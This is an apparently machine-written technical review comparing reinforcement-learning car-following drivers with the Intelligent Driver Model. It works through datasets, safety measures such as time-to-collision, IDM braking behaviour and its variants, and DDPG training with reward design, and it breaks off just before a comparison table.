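# Reinforcement-learning drivers and the Intelligent Driver Model compared: collisions, braking comfort and following gaps

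## The car-following task and how performance is measured

A car-following model describes how a driver, human or automatic, adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Traffic engineers use these models in simulations to study congestion, and designers of adaptive cruise control need similar models to determine when a car should brake. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), published in 2000, describes car-following with one short formula. Newer models use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how hard to accelerate or brake by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Since 2018, researchers have compared the two approaches, mostly in simulation, on how well they avoid collisions, how comfortably they brake and how much distance they keep.

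### One lane, two cars

In the car-following task, a follower drives behind a leader in a single lane, and the model controls only the follower's speed. At each time step, the model receives the follower's speed, the gap (the distance in metres from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper) and the closing speed (the follower's speed minus the leader's). It returns the follower's acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The simulator then advances both cars by one time step, typically a tenth of a second, and the cycle repeats. The leader's motion comes from a script or a recording, so the follower cannot affect it.

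Studies differ in the inputs they give the model and in how hard they let the follower brake. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, also included the follower's current acceleration as an input, and they allowed braking of up to 9 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, capped both acceleration and braking at 3 m/s², the range they found in recorded traffic. With a cap that low, the follower cannot avoid a collision in some emergencies, however well it drives. Both teams also let the simulated car reach any commanded acceleration instantly, which Hart and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation.

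### Formulas and learned drivers

In 1953, Pipes turned driving-code advice about safe distances into an equation, an early rule-based car-following model. In 1958, researchers at General Motors published a model in which the follower's acceleration responds to the difference in speed between the two cars. That model has no minimum distance, so a follower matching the leader's speed could keep any gap. In Gipps' 1981 model, the follower picks the highest speed from which it could still stop if the leader braked. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), credit this as a real advance but note that Gipps' equations come in separate pieces, which makes the transitions between driving states abrupt. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) combined a safe distance with a response to closing speed in a single smooth expression. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing,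 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), built it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, not to drive a car. Some sources date the model to 1999 because a preprint from that January, *Explanation of Observed Features of Self-Organization in Traffic Flow*, already uses it. By Zhou and colleagues' count, the 2000 paper had 3,458 citations by May 2025, more than any other classic car-following model.

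Learned models do without the hand-written formula. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace neural networks for car-following back to 2003, when Jia and colleagues trained a four-layer network to predict a follower's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed, the relative speed and the gap. This is supervised imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce what the human driver did in each situation, including any bad habits. Reinforcement learning replaces the human's answer with a reward, a score for each time step that the network learns to maximise over time. Zhu, Wang and Wang, whose paper first appeared in 2018, describe theirs as the first use of deep reinforcement learning for car-following. Their reward measured how closely the simulated car matched a recorded driver, so the model was still learning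 to imitate. The velocity-control paper by Zhu and colleagues rewarded safety, efficiency and comfort instead. Hart and colleagues went further and trained their driver behind randomly generated leaders, with no human follower to copy.

### The recordings

Four collections of real driving supply most of the leaders, and many of the human drivers, in these comparisons.

The first dataset belongs to the Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM) of the US Department of Transportation. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on a 30-story building filmed about 500 m of the I-80 freeway at Emeryville, California, on April 13, 2005. Software extracted every vehicle's position from the video every tenth of a second. The 45 minutes of data cover the build-up of an afternoon jam and then the full jam, so a driver trained on them learns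 almost entirely from slow traffic. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) point out in *The highD Dataset* that the raw tracks also contain collisions that never happened and physically impossible accelerations. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a reconstructed version for their velocity-control model, and kept 1,341 stretches in which one vehicle followed the same leader in one lane for more than 15 s.

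Krajewski and colleagues recorded their own dataset, highD, with a drone hovering beside motorways at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. It is much larger, with 110,000 vehicles, 16.5 hours of recordings and 45,000 km of driving. But each recording shows only about 420 m of road, and the median vehicle stays in view for 13.6 s, which is shorter than the NGSIM study's minimum for a usable stretch of following. The traffic is also mostly fast. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which mined highD for test scenarios at up to 60 km/h, notes that a dataset with more traffic jams would have suited the purpose better.

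Punzo, Formisano and Torrieri (2005) instead tracked a few cars closely over a longer distance. They fitted four cars with satellite receivers and drove them in a line (a platoon) along single-lane roads around Naples, on one day in October 2002 and another in February 2003. A researcher drove the lead car, and the students driving behind did not know the aim of the experiment. The five runs total about 24 minutes. Hart and colleagues later tested their reinforcement-learning driver behind 15 leaders from the Naples experiments, probably the whole set, since five runs with three leader-follower pairs each make 15. Measurement error is a problem even in these data. Punzo and colleagues calculate that errors of 10 cm in the same direction at every reading add up to 2 m within two seconds, enough to make cars stopped 1 m apart appear to overlap.

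The Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study followed ordinary drivers over a much longer period. Between December 2012 and December 2015, 60 drivers covered 161,055 km in five cars fitted with radar and cameras. For their human-like model, Zhu and colleagues used only 100 car-following periods from each of 20 drivers, which total 827 minutes and average about 25 s each.

### The measures, on one example

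Suppose a follower travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 20 m behind a leader travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The closing speed is 10 m/s.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | follower's front bumper to leader's rear bumper | 20 m |
| Time gap | gap ÷ follower's speed | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 s |
| Time headway | (gap + leader's length) ÷ follower's speed | 25 ÷ 15 = 1.67 s, for a leader 5 m long |
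| Time-to-collision (TTC) | gap ÷ closing speed | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 s |
| Required deceleration | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 m/s² |
| Jerk | change in acceleration ÷ time taken | 2.5 m/s³ if braking rises from 0 to 2.5 m/s² in 1 s |

Time headway is the time between the two cars passing the same point on the road, and the formula assumes that the follower holds its speed. Papers often confuse it with the time gap, which is measured from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) calls this gap "time headway", and Zhou and colleagues use both names for the same IDM parameter. The two measures differ by a third of a second in the example, but at 5 m/s they would differ by a full second. The engineering body SAE tried to standardize such terms in *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures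 and Statistics* (2015), but usage evidently remains inconsistent.

Zhu and colleagues list several countries' headway rules and advice in their velocity-control paper. Several American training programmes teach that it is hard to drive safely with a headway under 2 s. Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s, and Swedish police fine at 1 s. The follower in the example has a headway above both fine thresholds, but it will hit the leader in two seconds unless one of the drivers acts.

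Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until impact if neither car changes speed. Required deceleration is the smallest constant braking that avoids the collision if the leader keeps its present speed. It equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, so a follower 20 m behind the leader and closing at 10 m/s needs 2.5 m/s². The 2 is there because, under constant braking, the average closing speed is half the initial one. *Traffic flow clustering framework using drone video trajectories* (2023) gives this formula under the measure's usual name, "deceleration rate to avoid a crash" (DRAC). Hart and colleagues print it without the 2, which would give 5 m/s² in this example. Their reward penalises the learned driver once the calculated value passes 2 m/s², so if their code matches the printed formula, the penalty begins when the car needs only 1 m/s². A variant called the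 Crash Potential Index, described in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023), estimates the probability that the required deceleration exceeds what the vehicle can deliver.

Unlike the other measures, jerk can't be determined from a single instant, because it depends on how suddenly the follower brakes. Hart and colleagues use 2 m/s³ as the limit for comfortable jerk in their reward, but 1.5 m/s³ when they discuss their results. If the follower in the example starts from zero acceleration and increases its braking at exactly 2 m/s³, it hits the leader after about 2.6 s, while still closing at roughly 3.5 m/s. It therefore can't stay within the comfort limit and avoid a collision, even though the required deceleration is a modest 2.5 m/s², because that figure is calculated as if the follower braked at the full rate from the first instant.

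### Why studies rarely count crashes

Real crashes are too rare for crash counts to be a practical way to compare two drivers' safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2024 at 39,254, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. The National Safety Council reproduces the agency's estimate of 6.18 million police-reported crashes of all kinds for the same year, or about one per 530,000 miles (860,000 km). At this rate, the expected number of crashes is about 0.2 in the entire Shanghai study and 0.05 in highD. Serious harm is rarer still. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries.

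Simulation removes the limit on mileage and lets researchers stage emergencies at will. It does not help much with ordinary following, where a competent model never crashes. Hart and colleagues' learned driver had no collisions in any of their tests. Because collision counts can't show which driver is safer when both are zero, they used time-to-collision (TTC) instead.

Most of the field does the same, using surrogate safety measures. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) gives the typical reasoning that crashes are rare and random, and that waiting for them means acting only after the harm, whereas near misses are frequent and observable. The weak point is inferring crash risk from near misses. Published danger thresholds for TTC range from 1.5 s to 5 s, so the example state, at 2 s, counts as dangerous in some papers and acceptable in others. *Simulating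 the Unseen* (2025) adds that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 s end safely, and concludes that such measures can rank the severity of situations but cannot give the absolute risk. A driver that spends half as much time below some TTC threshold as another is probably more cautious when closing on the vehicle ahead, but would not necessarily have half as many crashes.

TTC also fails to capture the risk of following closely at equal speeds. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, 5 m apart, the closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, which is perfect driving by either measure. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower takes one second to react before braking equally hard, the gap shrinks by 3 m during that second. The remaining 2 m disappear in another third of a second, and the cars collide at a closing speed of 6 m/s. *Modeling driver's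 evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022), which traces TTC to Hayward (1972), lists this as one of TTC's two major shortcomings.

Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, examined 745,540 video frames of car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51.2% of them the follower was no faster than the leader, so TTC was undefined. Laughter then calculated what would have happened in those frames if the leader had suddenly braked, using the same 6 m/s² braking and one-second reaction time as above and assuming that the follower kept up any acceleration until it reacted. The cars would have collided in 7.6% of those frames. Only the 7.6% figure depends on the assumed braking and reaction time.

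A driver that tailgates at the same speed as the car ahead can score very well on time to collision (TTC), because the gap isn't closing. The time gap, which is the following distance divided by the follower's speed, reveals the tailgating. At 15 m/s, a 5 m gap is a third of a second. *The Relationship between Different Safety Indicators in Car-following Situations*, an analysis of real driving in China, recommends using the time gap at high speeds and both measures at low speeds.

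## How the Intelligent Driver Model decides when to brake

At every time step, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes a desired gap from the following car's speed and how fast it is closing on the car ahead. The more the actual gap falls short of the desired gap, the harder the following car brakes.

### The formula

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (desired gap / s)²]

desired gap = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

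Here v is the follower's speed, s the actual gap and Δv the closing speed. The other six symbols are parameters that describe the driver. The table compares their values in this section's worked example with those from Treiber and colleagues (2000) and the motorway values listed as typical in Treiber and Kesting's textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*.

| Parameter | Meaning | Worked example | 2000 paper | Textbook |
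|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed | 15 m/s | 33.3 m/s | 33.3 m/s |
| T | desired time gap | 1.5 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s |
| s₀ | minimum gap, at standstill | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 2 m/s² | 0.73 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| b | comfortable deceleration | 2 m/s² | 1.67 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | acceleration exponent | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The free-road term, 1 − (v/v₀)^δ, sets how hard the follower accelerates when nothing is ahead. The car accelerates at a from a standstill. With δ = 4, it has 94% of that acceleration at half its desired speed, and the acceleration falls to zero as the car reaches v₀. In the example state (15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 5 m/s), the follower is at its desired speed, so this term is zero.

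The static part of the desired gap, s₀ + vT, is the distance the driver wants at a steady speed. Here it is 2 + 15 × 1.5 = 24.5 m. A 20 m gap would therefore be too short even if the leader were also travelling at 15 m/s, and the formula would give an acceleration of 2 × [0 − (24.5/20)²] = −3.0 m/s².

The closing-speed term, vΔv / (2√(ab)), adds 15 × 10 / 4 = 37.5 m. That makes the desired gap 62 m, about three times the actual gap of 20 m. The resulting acceleration is 2 × [0 − (62/20)²] = −19.2 m/s², although the required deceleration in the same state is only 2.5 m/s².

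Much of the excess comes from adding the two distances before squaring them. Squared separately, the static part would produce 3.0 m/s² of braking and the closing-speed part 7.0 m/s². The cross term adds the remaining 9.2 m/s². The closing-speed part is already high because it multiplies the closing speed by the follower's full speed, which suits a stationary obstacle but is very cautious behind a leader that keeps moving.

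The formula for the desired gap in the 2000 paper has no max(0, …), so the desired gap becomes negative when the leader pulls away fast enough. The model squares the desired gap, so a negative value still causes braking. Behind a leader at 35 m/s, the example follower would have a desired gap of −50.5 m and would brake exactly as it would for +50.5 m.

### Why simulations cap the braking

A simulation that applied the formula literally would let the IDM follower brake at 19 m/s², about twice the dry-road limit of 9 m/s² for an ordinary car. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009) limit braking to 8 m/s² in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, note that common traffic simulators such as SUMO and Aimsun also clip unbounded values, but object that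 the clipped model may lose properties that hold for the original equations.

In the example, the follower avoids a collision despite the cap. Braking at 8 m/s², it matches the leader's speed after using 6.25 m of the 20 m gap. Even at 3 m/s², the most that Zhu and colleagues allow, it uses 16.7 m. With a smaller gap or a larger speed difference, the cap can determine whether the follower hits the leader, so two studies that test "the IDM" with different caps may be testing rather different drivers.

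### Comfortable braking, and harder braking in emergencies

The braking rule is easiest to understand for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The required deceleration is then v²/(2s). If the closing-speed part outweighs everything else, the IDM formula reduces to

braking = (required deceleration)² / b

When the required deceleration is below b, the follower brakes less than it needs to, so the requirement rises towards b. When it is above b, the follower brakes more than it needs to, and the requirement falls back towards b. Treiber and Kesting call the strategy self-regulating because the approach tends towards a comfortable stop in both cases. Treiber and colleagues point out that this stabilising effect disappears if the square is replaced by an exponent of 1 or less. With an exponent of 1, the follower would brake at just the required rate and never bring an emergency back under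 control.

A low "comfortable deceleration" b produces harder braking at the start. Treiber and Kesting illustrate this with a car travelling at 54 km/h when a traffic light 60 m ahead turns red, which requires a deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². For a driver with b = 1 m/s² this is an emergency, and the reduced formula initially gives about 3.5 m/s². A driver with b = 4 m/s² starts at about 0.9 m/s², so the required deceleration rises as the car approaches the light. The terms left out of the reduced formula add more caution, and in a long approach the first car never quite reaches b.

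The model can brake much earlier than necessary. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, simulated a car approaching a stationary leader at 120 km/h, using the parameters from 2000. The car began to slow more than 1,000 m before the leader, although a one-second reaction and comfortable braking would take only 366 m. At the desired speed the free-road term is zero, so a leader at any distance causes some braking.

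### When the IDM cannot collide

Treiber and colleagues described the model as accident-free in 2000. Treiber and Kesting later added an exception for "very unrealistic parameters under specific circumstances". Albeaik and colleagues prove that the model is accident-free if the gap is positive at the start, the leader never reverses, the leader's braking has a finite limit, and the equations have a solution over the period in question. The follower must also obey the formula continuously, without delay, and brake as hard as the formula requires.

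Under these conditions the gap never falls below a positive bound. For a follower that starts out faster than its leader, the bound is the smaller of

[A − √(A² − 4aKs₀²)] / (2K)  and  s₀√(a/K)

where K is a plus the leader's hardest braking, and A = K × (initial gap) + as₀²/(initial gap) + Δv²/2. In the worked example, with a leader that holds its speed, K is 2 and A is 90.4, which guarantees a gap of about 9 cm. If the leader may brake at 9 m/s², the guarantee shrinks to 3 cm. The actual gap should stay much larger, because the proof ignores most of the braking term.

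The IDM assumes unlimited braking, but real cars can brake only so hard, so Zhou and colleagues call it collision-free only within physical braking limits. They also warn that a model built never to crash is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. Zero collisions in an undemanding simulation are therefore weak evidence of how safe the IDM would be on a road.

### Where the guarantee fails

A follower closing at 10 m/s from 5 m away must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, which ordinary brakes can't do whatever formula controls them. A poor choice of b could cause trouble even when the follower starts from a safe distance. Because the self-regulating strategy lets the required deceleration climb towards b, b should be well below the cap.

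Jin shows that capping braking can remove a simpler model's guarantee of safety. The model, an extension of Newell's, sets the follower's speed from the gap alone. Without a cap, it stops a car safely from 30 m/s behind a standing leader, but only by braking at up to 18.75 m/s². With braking capped at a comfortable rate, the car starts to slow too late and hits the leader. The IDM is less prone to this failure because it responds to closing speed and starts braking much earlier.

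The formula also omits reaction time. Kesting and colleagues note that the IDM is safe even with T set to zero, which could not be true of a human driver. In the example, a one-second delay uses up 10 m of the gap before braking starts and doubles the required deceleration to 5 m/s². *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) states that long delays can lead to collisions and describes a version of the IDM that switches to an emergency mode at a set time-to-collision.

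In *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing add a reaction delay by feeding the formula old values of the gap, speed and closing speed. Their simulated drivers compensate by estimating how much the gap has changed since then and by watching several cars ahead. With enough anticipation, a line of cars stayed stable at reaction times of up to 1.5 s, equal to the time gap. The simulation's time step can also add a delay, since updating every 2 s has about the same effect as a 1 s reaction time.

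The IDM can also brake too hard when a car cuts in but poses little danger. Kesting and colleagues simulated a car cutting in 10 m ahead of an IDM car, with both travelling at 80 km/h. The gap isn't closing, so the required deceleration is zero. But the desired gap is about 35 m, so the formula gives roughly −16 m/s² with their parameters. The simulated IDM car braked at the 8 m/s² limit, which would surprise a driver behind it on a real road.

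Finally, an IDM car can drive backwards. If the follower is stationary and closer than s₀, the formula reduces to a × [1 − (s₀/s)²], which is negative, so the car reverses to restore its minimum gap. Albeaik and colleagues note that lane changes and on-ramps can easily create this state in a simulator. They also show that the speed can fall to minus infinity in finite time. Their general proof requires a desired speed below roughly s₀/T, which is walking pace for typical values, so simple reversing is the likelier fault when the desired speed is a normal road speed.

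Jin finds that the car can also roll back slightly at the end of a normal stop, because its speed oscillates around zero as it settles at the minimum gap. In Jin's linear approximation, this happens when T² is less than 2s₀/a. The 2000 values meet this condition, but those in the worked example do not.

### The repairs

To prevent cars from reversing, the online traffic simulator described in *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* replaces a negative next speed with zero and moves the car only as far as it would have travelled before stopping. Albeaik and colleagues show that if a program treats negative speeds as zero but lets the underlying value keep falling, the car waits too long before moving off again. One of their solutions changes the acceleration, and McCreesh, Gupta and Smith (2026), in *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction*,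 use a version in which a stationary car closer than s₀ to the car ahead has zero acceleration.

Treiber and Kesting's improved IDM corrects two other faults without adding a parameter. One is the reaction to driving above the desired speed. Suppose a car with the textbook parameters enters a 54 km/h zone at 120 km/h. The original free-road term gives about −23 m/s² on an empty road, while the improved version gives −1.3 m/s² and can never exceed b. The other correction concerns the equilibrium gap, which in the original grows far beyond s₀ + vT near the desired speed. The improved formula separates the cases in which the actual gap is larger or smaller than the desired one:

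- If the gap is too small, acceleration = a × [1 − (desired gap / s)²].
- If the gap is large enough, acceleration = f × [1 − (desired gap / s)^(2a/f)], where f is the free-road acceleration.

These two lines apply up to the desired speed. Above that speed, the follower uses the new free-road deceleration, plus the braking from the first line when the gap is too small. With the parameters from 2000, a car at 120 km/h would now start braking about 560 m from a stationary leader. The improvement changes little in emergencies, and the worked example still gives −17.2 m/s².

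The adaptive-cruise version deals with cut-ins. Kesting and colleagues observed that human drivers don't normally expect the car ahead to make an emergency stop without a reason. Their constant-acceleration heuristic therefore calculates a second acceleration by assuming that both cars will keep their present acceleration for the next few seconds. Behind a leader at constant speed, it gives exactly the required deceleration. It can't control a car by itself because it gives no braking when the speeds are equal, even 1 m behind the leader.

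The model therefore uses the heuristic to judge whether the IDM is overreacting. If the IDM brakes no harder than the heuristic, its value stands. Otherwise

acceleration = (1 − c) × IDM + c × [heuristic + b × tanh((IDM − heuristic)/b)]

where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and +1, and c is a "coolness factor", normally 0.99. The follower thus brakes at most about b harder than the heuristic, plus 1% of whatever the IDM gives. Treiber and Kesting's later version of the formula uses the improved IDM. In the worked example the heuristic gives −2.5 m/s² and the combined model −4.6 m/s², which is within any car's ability and still leaves a margin.

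In the 80 km/h cut-in, Kesting and colleagues' adaptive-cruise car braked at about 2 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². They also tested a dangerous cut-in with the same 10 m gap but a closing speed of 30 km/h. Both cars started braking near the limit, but the adaptive-cruise car eased off sooner and came within 4 m of the leader, compared with 5.5 m for the IDM car. The raw IDM value in this case is beyond −200 m/s², so its 1% share alone adds more than 2 m/s² of braking. The gentler response requires an extra input, the leader's acceleration, which the car has to estimate from changes in speed.

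### Gipps and Krauss: choosing a safe speed

The Gipps and Krauss models calculate the follower's next speed instead of its acceleration. In Treiber and Kesting's simplified form of the Gipps model, the leader may brake to a standstill at rate b, and the follower reacts after a time Δt and then brakes at the same rate. The highest speed that preserves the minimum gap is

safe speed = −bΔt + √(b²Δt² + (leader's speed)² + 2b(s − s₀))

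The follower's next speed is the lowest of this safe speed, its desired speed and the speed it can reach by accelerating. In the worked example, with b = 2 m/s² and Δt = 1 s, the safe speed is 8.05 m/s. The follower has to slow by almost 7 m/s in one second, so b doesn't limit the actual braking. For a mild cut-in that halves the normal gap at 72 km/h, Treiber and Kesting calculate braking of 0.93 m/s² for the Gipps model and 2.81 m/s² for the IDM.

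The simplified Gipps model uses a single braking value, b, for both comfortable and emergency braking. If b is the hardest possible braking, the follower brakes at full force for every stop, but if b is a comfortable value, the follower can hit a leader that brakes harder. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) reproduces Gipps' original formula, which includes a separate estimate of the leader's maximum braking. Jin adds that the simplified formula can require the square root of a negative number when the follower is closer than s₀ to a very slow leader.

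The Krauss model, which *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes as widely used in simulators such as SUMO, also balances stopping distances. *Breakdown and recovery in traffic flow models* derives its safe speed from the condition that the follower's reaction and braking distances must not exceed the gap plus the leader's braking distance. With a reaction time τ, the result is

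safe speed = v_L + (s − v_Lτ) / ((v + v_L)/(2b) + τ)

where v_L is the leader's speed. The model then subtracts a random amount to imitate imperfect driving. Before that subtraction, the example gives 7.5 m/s, slightly stricter than Gipps. In an emergency test in *SEIDM* (2026), which proposes another IDM variant, the Krauss follower braked as hard as 7.01 m/s².

Its guarantee also has conditions. *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models* cites a proof that the version without randomness is crash-free if the time step is no longer than the reaction time and the leader never brakes harder than b. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) adds that the time gap must be at least one time step.

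These models perform similarly in ordinary traffic. When Hou and colleagues fitted five of them, including the IDM, its adaptive-cruise version and Gipps, to recordings of Michigan drivers in congestion, all five performed about equally well.

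## How a reinforcement-learning driver is trained

The IDM has six parameters, each of which a traffic engineer can explain in a few words. A reinforcement-learning driver replaces the IDM's formula with a small neural network, and training sets the network's weights, the numbers that turn inputs into an acceleration. The driving style results from the researchers' decisions about what the network observes, how hard it may brake, how to score each time step and which lead vehicles it follows in training.

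### What the network receives and returns

The network's inputs at each time step form the state, its output is the action, and the function that links them is the policy. Zhu and colleagues use three inputs: the follower's speed, the gap and the relative speed. These feed one hidden layer of 30 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or otherwise passes on zero. The output layer maps the result to the range −1 to 1, and multiplying by 3 gives an acceleration in m/s². With ordinary, fully connected layers, this network has 151 weights. The team also tried deeper networks, which did not perform significantly better.

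Hart and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each (about 1,250 weights) and scale its inputs to similar ranges. For the example follower (15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 5 m/s), the inputs would be 1 for its speed, −0.67 for the relative speed and 0.1 for the gap. The fourth input, its current acceleration, would be 0.82 if the car is neither accelerating nor braking. This input matters because both teams penalise jerk, which depends on the previous acceleration. Zhu and colleagues' network doesn't receive that value, so its output can't depend on whether braking at 2 m/s² would continue the car's current braking or jolt the passengers.

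Zhu and colleagues limit the car's acceleration to between −3 and +3 m/s², and Hart and colleagues limit it to between −9 and +2 m/s². From 15 m/s, the first car therefore needs at least 37.5 m to stop and the second at least 12.5 m. Hart and colleagues argue that because earlier learned drivers could not brake fully, they are suitable only for situations that are not safety-critical.

### How much the future counts

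The network learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current time step, r₁ for the next, and so on. Zhu and colleagues use a discount factor γ of 0.90, and Hart and colleagues use 0.95. The discount applies at every time step, ten times a second, so a reward one second away counts for 35% of its value with γ = 0.90 and 60% with γ = 0.95. At four seconds, the figures are 1.5% and 13%.

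Without the future terms, the driver would not learn to brake before a penalty began. Hart and colleagues report that their driver responds even to low closing speeds, which their reward does not penalise, and they suggest it does so because early braking can prevent a critical situation later. Zhu and colleagues' driver gives less weight to future penalties, and one 5 s away counts for only about half a percent of its full value. A car braking at 3 m/s² takes that long to stop from 15 m/s, so the driver has to learn from penalties that begin well before a crash. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in a 2019 draft, which would have kept 67% of the value of a penalty four seconds away.

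### The actor-critic loop

Both teams trained their networks with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) developed for tasks with continuous actions in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. Its predecessor, the Deep Q-Network, learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each available move and picking the best. It can't compare every possible acceleration this way, because acceleration can take any value in a range. A programmer could restrict acceleration to steps of, for example, 0.5 m/s², but at ten decisions per second each one-step change would produce a jerk of 5 m/s³.

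DDPG therefore trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and turns a state into an acceleration. The critic takes a state and an acceleration and estimates the return that would follow. The algorithm also keeps a slowly changing copy of each, called a target network. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the actor's acceleration and adds random noise, so that the car also tries actions the actor would not have chosen.
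2. It advances the simulation by 0.1 s and calculates the reward.
3. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which discards its oldest entries when full. Zhu and colleagues' buffer holds 20,000 steps, or 33 minutes of driving. Hart and colleagues' holds 100,000, or nearly three hours.
4. It draws a random batch from the buffer, of 1,024 steps for Zhu and colleagues and 32 for Hart and colleagues. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, and the training method works best on unrelated examples.
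5. For each step in the batch, it calculates a target value: the reward plus γ times the target networks' estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the critic to bring its estimate closer to this target.
6. It works out whether the critic's estimate would rise with slightly more or slightly less acceleration, and adjusts the actor's weights in that direction.
7. It moves each target network 0.1% of the way towards the network it copies.

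If a step earns a reward of −0.16 and the target networks estimate the value of the next state at 2, then with γ = 0.90 the target value is −0.16 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.64. If the critic had estimated 2.5 for this state and action, its estimate was too high, and the adjustment lowers it. Over many such adjustments, a penalty also lowers the estimates for the earlier decisions that led to it.

The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so errors could compound if those estimates changed at full speed. The target networks reduce this risk by making the estimates used for training change more slowly. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks was very poor in many of their tasks.

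Both teams generate the noise with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random value that drifts back towards zero but stays similar from one step to the next. The car therefore brakes a little too hard or too gently for a while, and the driver can learn from the result. Independent random errors every tenth of a second would largely cancel out, and the car would hardly leave its usual path.

Training with DDPG does not always produce a good driver. Lillicrap and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a racing game, where, with the same settings, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap and others failed to produce a sensible policy. Hart and colleagues describe their own training as "quite unstable", a known problem with DDPG.

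### Zhu and colleagues' reward

reward = safety term + headway term − jerk²/3600

- The safety term is ln(TTC/4) when the time-to-collision is between 0 and 4 s, and zero otherwise.
- The headway term is 1/(hσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln h − μ)²/(2σ²)), where h is the time headway, μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365.

The safety term falls towards minus infinity as a collision approaches. Zhu and colleagues call this a severe punishment, but the term is logarithmic and falls slowly. A TTC of 0.1 s subtracts 3.7 points, which the driver regains in six time steps at the ideal headway. The team tried TTC limits from 1 to 9 s and found that the choice made little difference to the final driving. The 2019 draft used 7 s because 10% of the recorded TTCs fell below that value.

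The headway term is a lognormal curve, a skewed bell shape with a long right-hand tail, fitted to the headways of human drivers in the I-80 recordings. It peaks at a value of about 0.66 at 1.26 s, which is the most common headway in the fitted distribution and is shorter than the average. About two-thirds of the distribution lies above 1.26 s, so a driver that maximises this term follows more closely than most of the people in the data.

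The divisor in the jerk term, 3,600, is the square of the largest possible jerk, 60 m/s³, which occurs when acceleration goes from −3 to +3 m/s² in one time step. The penalty is therefore tiny in normal driving, about 0.001 for a jerk of 2 m/s³. The three terms have equal weights, and there is no term for speed, so the reward does not discourage the car from following a speeding leader.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses this design's headway curve, with the same μ and σ, but lowers the TTC limit to 2 s. It therefore gives no safety penalty in the example state, where the TTC is exactly 2 s.

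### Hart and colleagues' reward

reward = safety term + 0.5 × gap term − 0.004 × (jerk/2)²

- The safety term is −tanh((required deceleration − 2)/9) when the required deceleration exceeds the comfortable 2 m/s², and zero otherwise. The 9 is the hardest possible braking.
- The gap term compares the actual gap s with a desired gap of vT + s₀, the same as the static part of the IDM's. Up to about the desired gap, it is exp(−½ × [(s − desired gap)/(0.5 × desired gap)]²), a bell curve with a maximum of 1. Beyond that, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a gap of 15v + 4 metres.

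The safety term can't go below −1, because tanh levels off, and Hart and colleagues found that this limit made learning more stable. They chose the weights of 0.5 and 0.004 by experiment. The long straight line in the gap term is also deliberate, because a steep drop would encourage the follower to rush towards the desired gap. With a gentle slope, the follower loses little reward by slowing down early and approaching comfortably.

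### Scoring the same situations

The table shows both rewards for a follower travelling at 15 m/s behind a leader 5 m long. The follower's acceleration is taken to be constant, so the jerk terms are zero.

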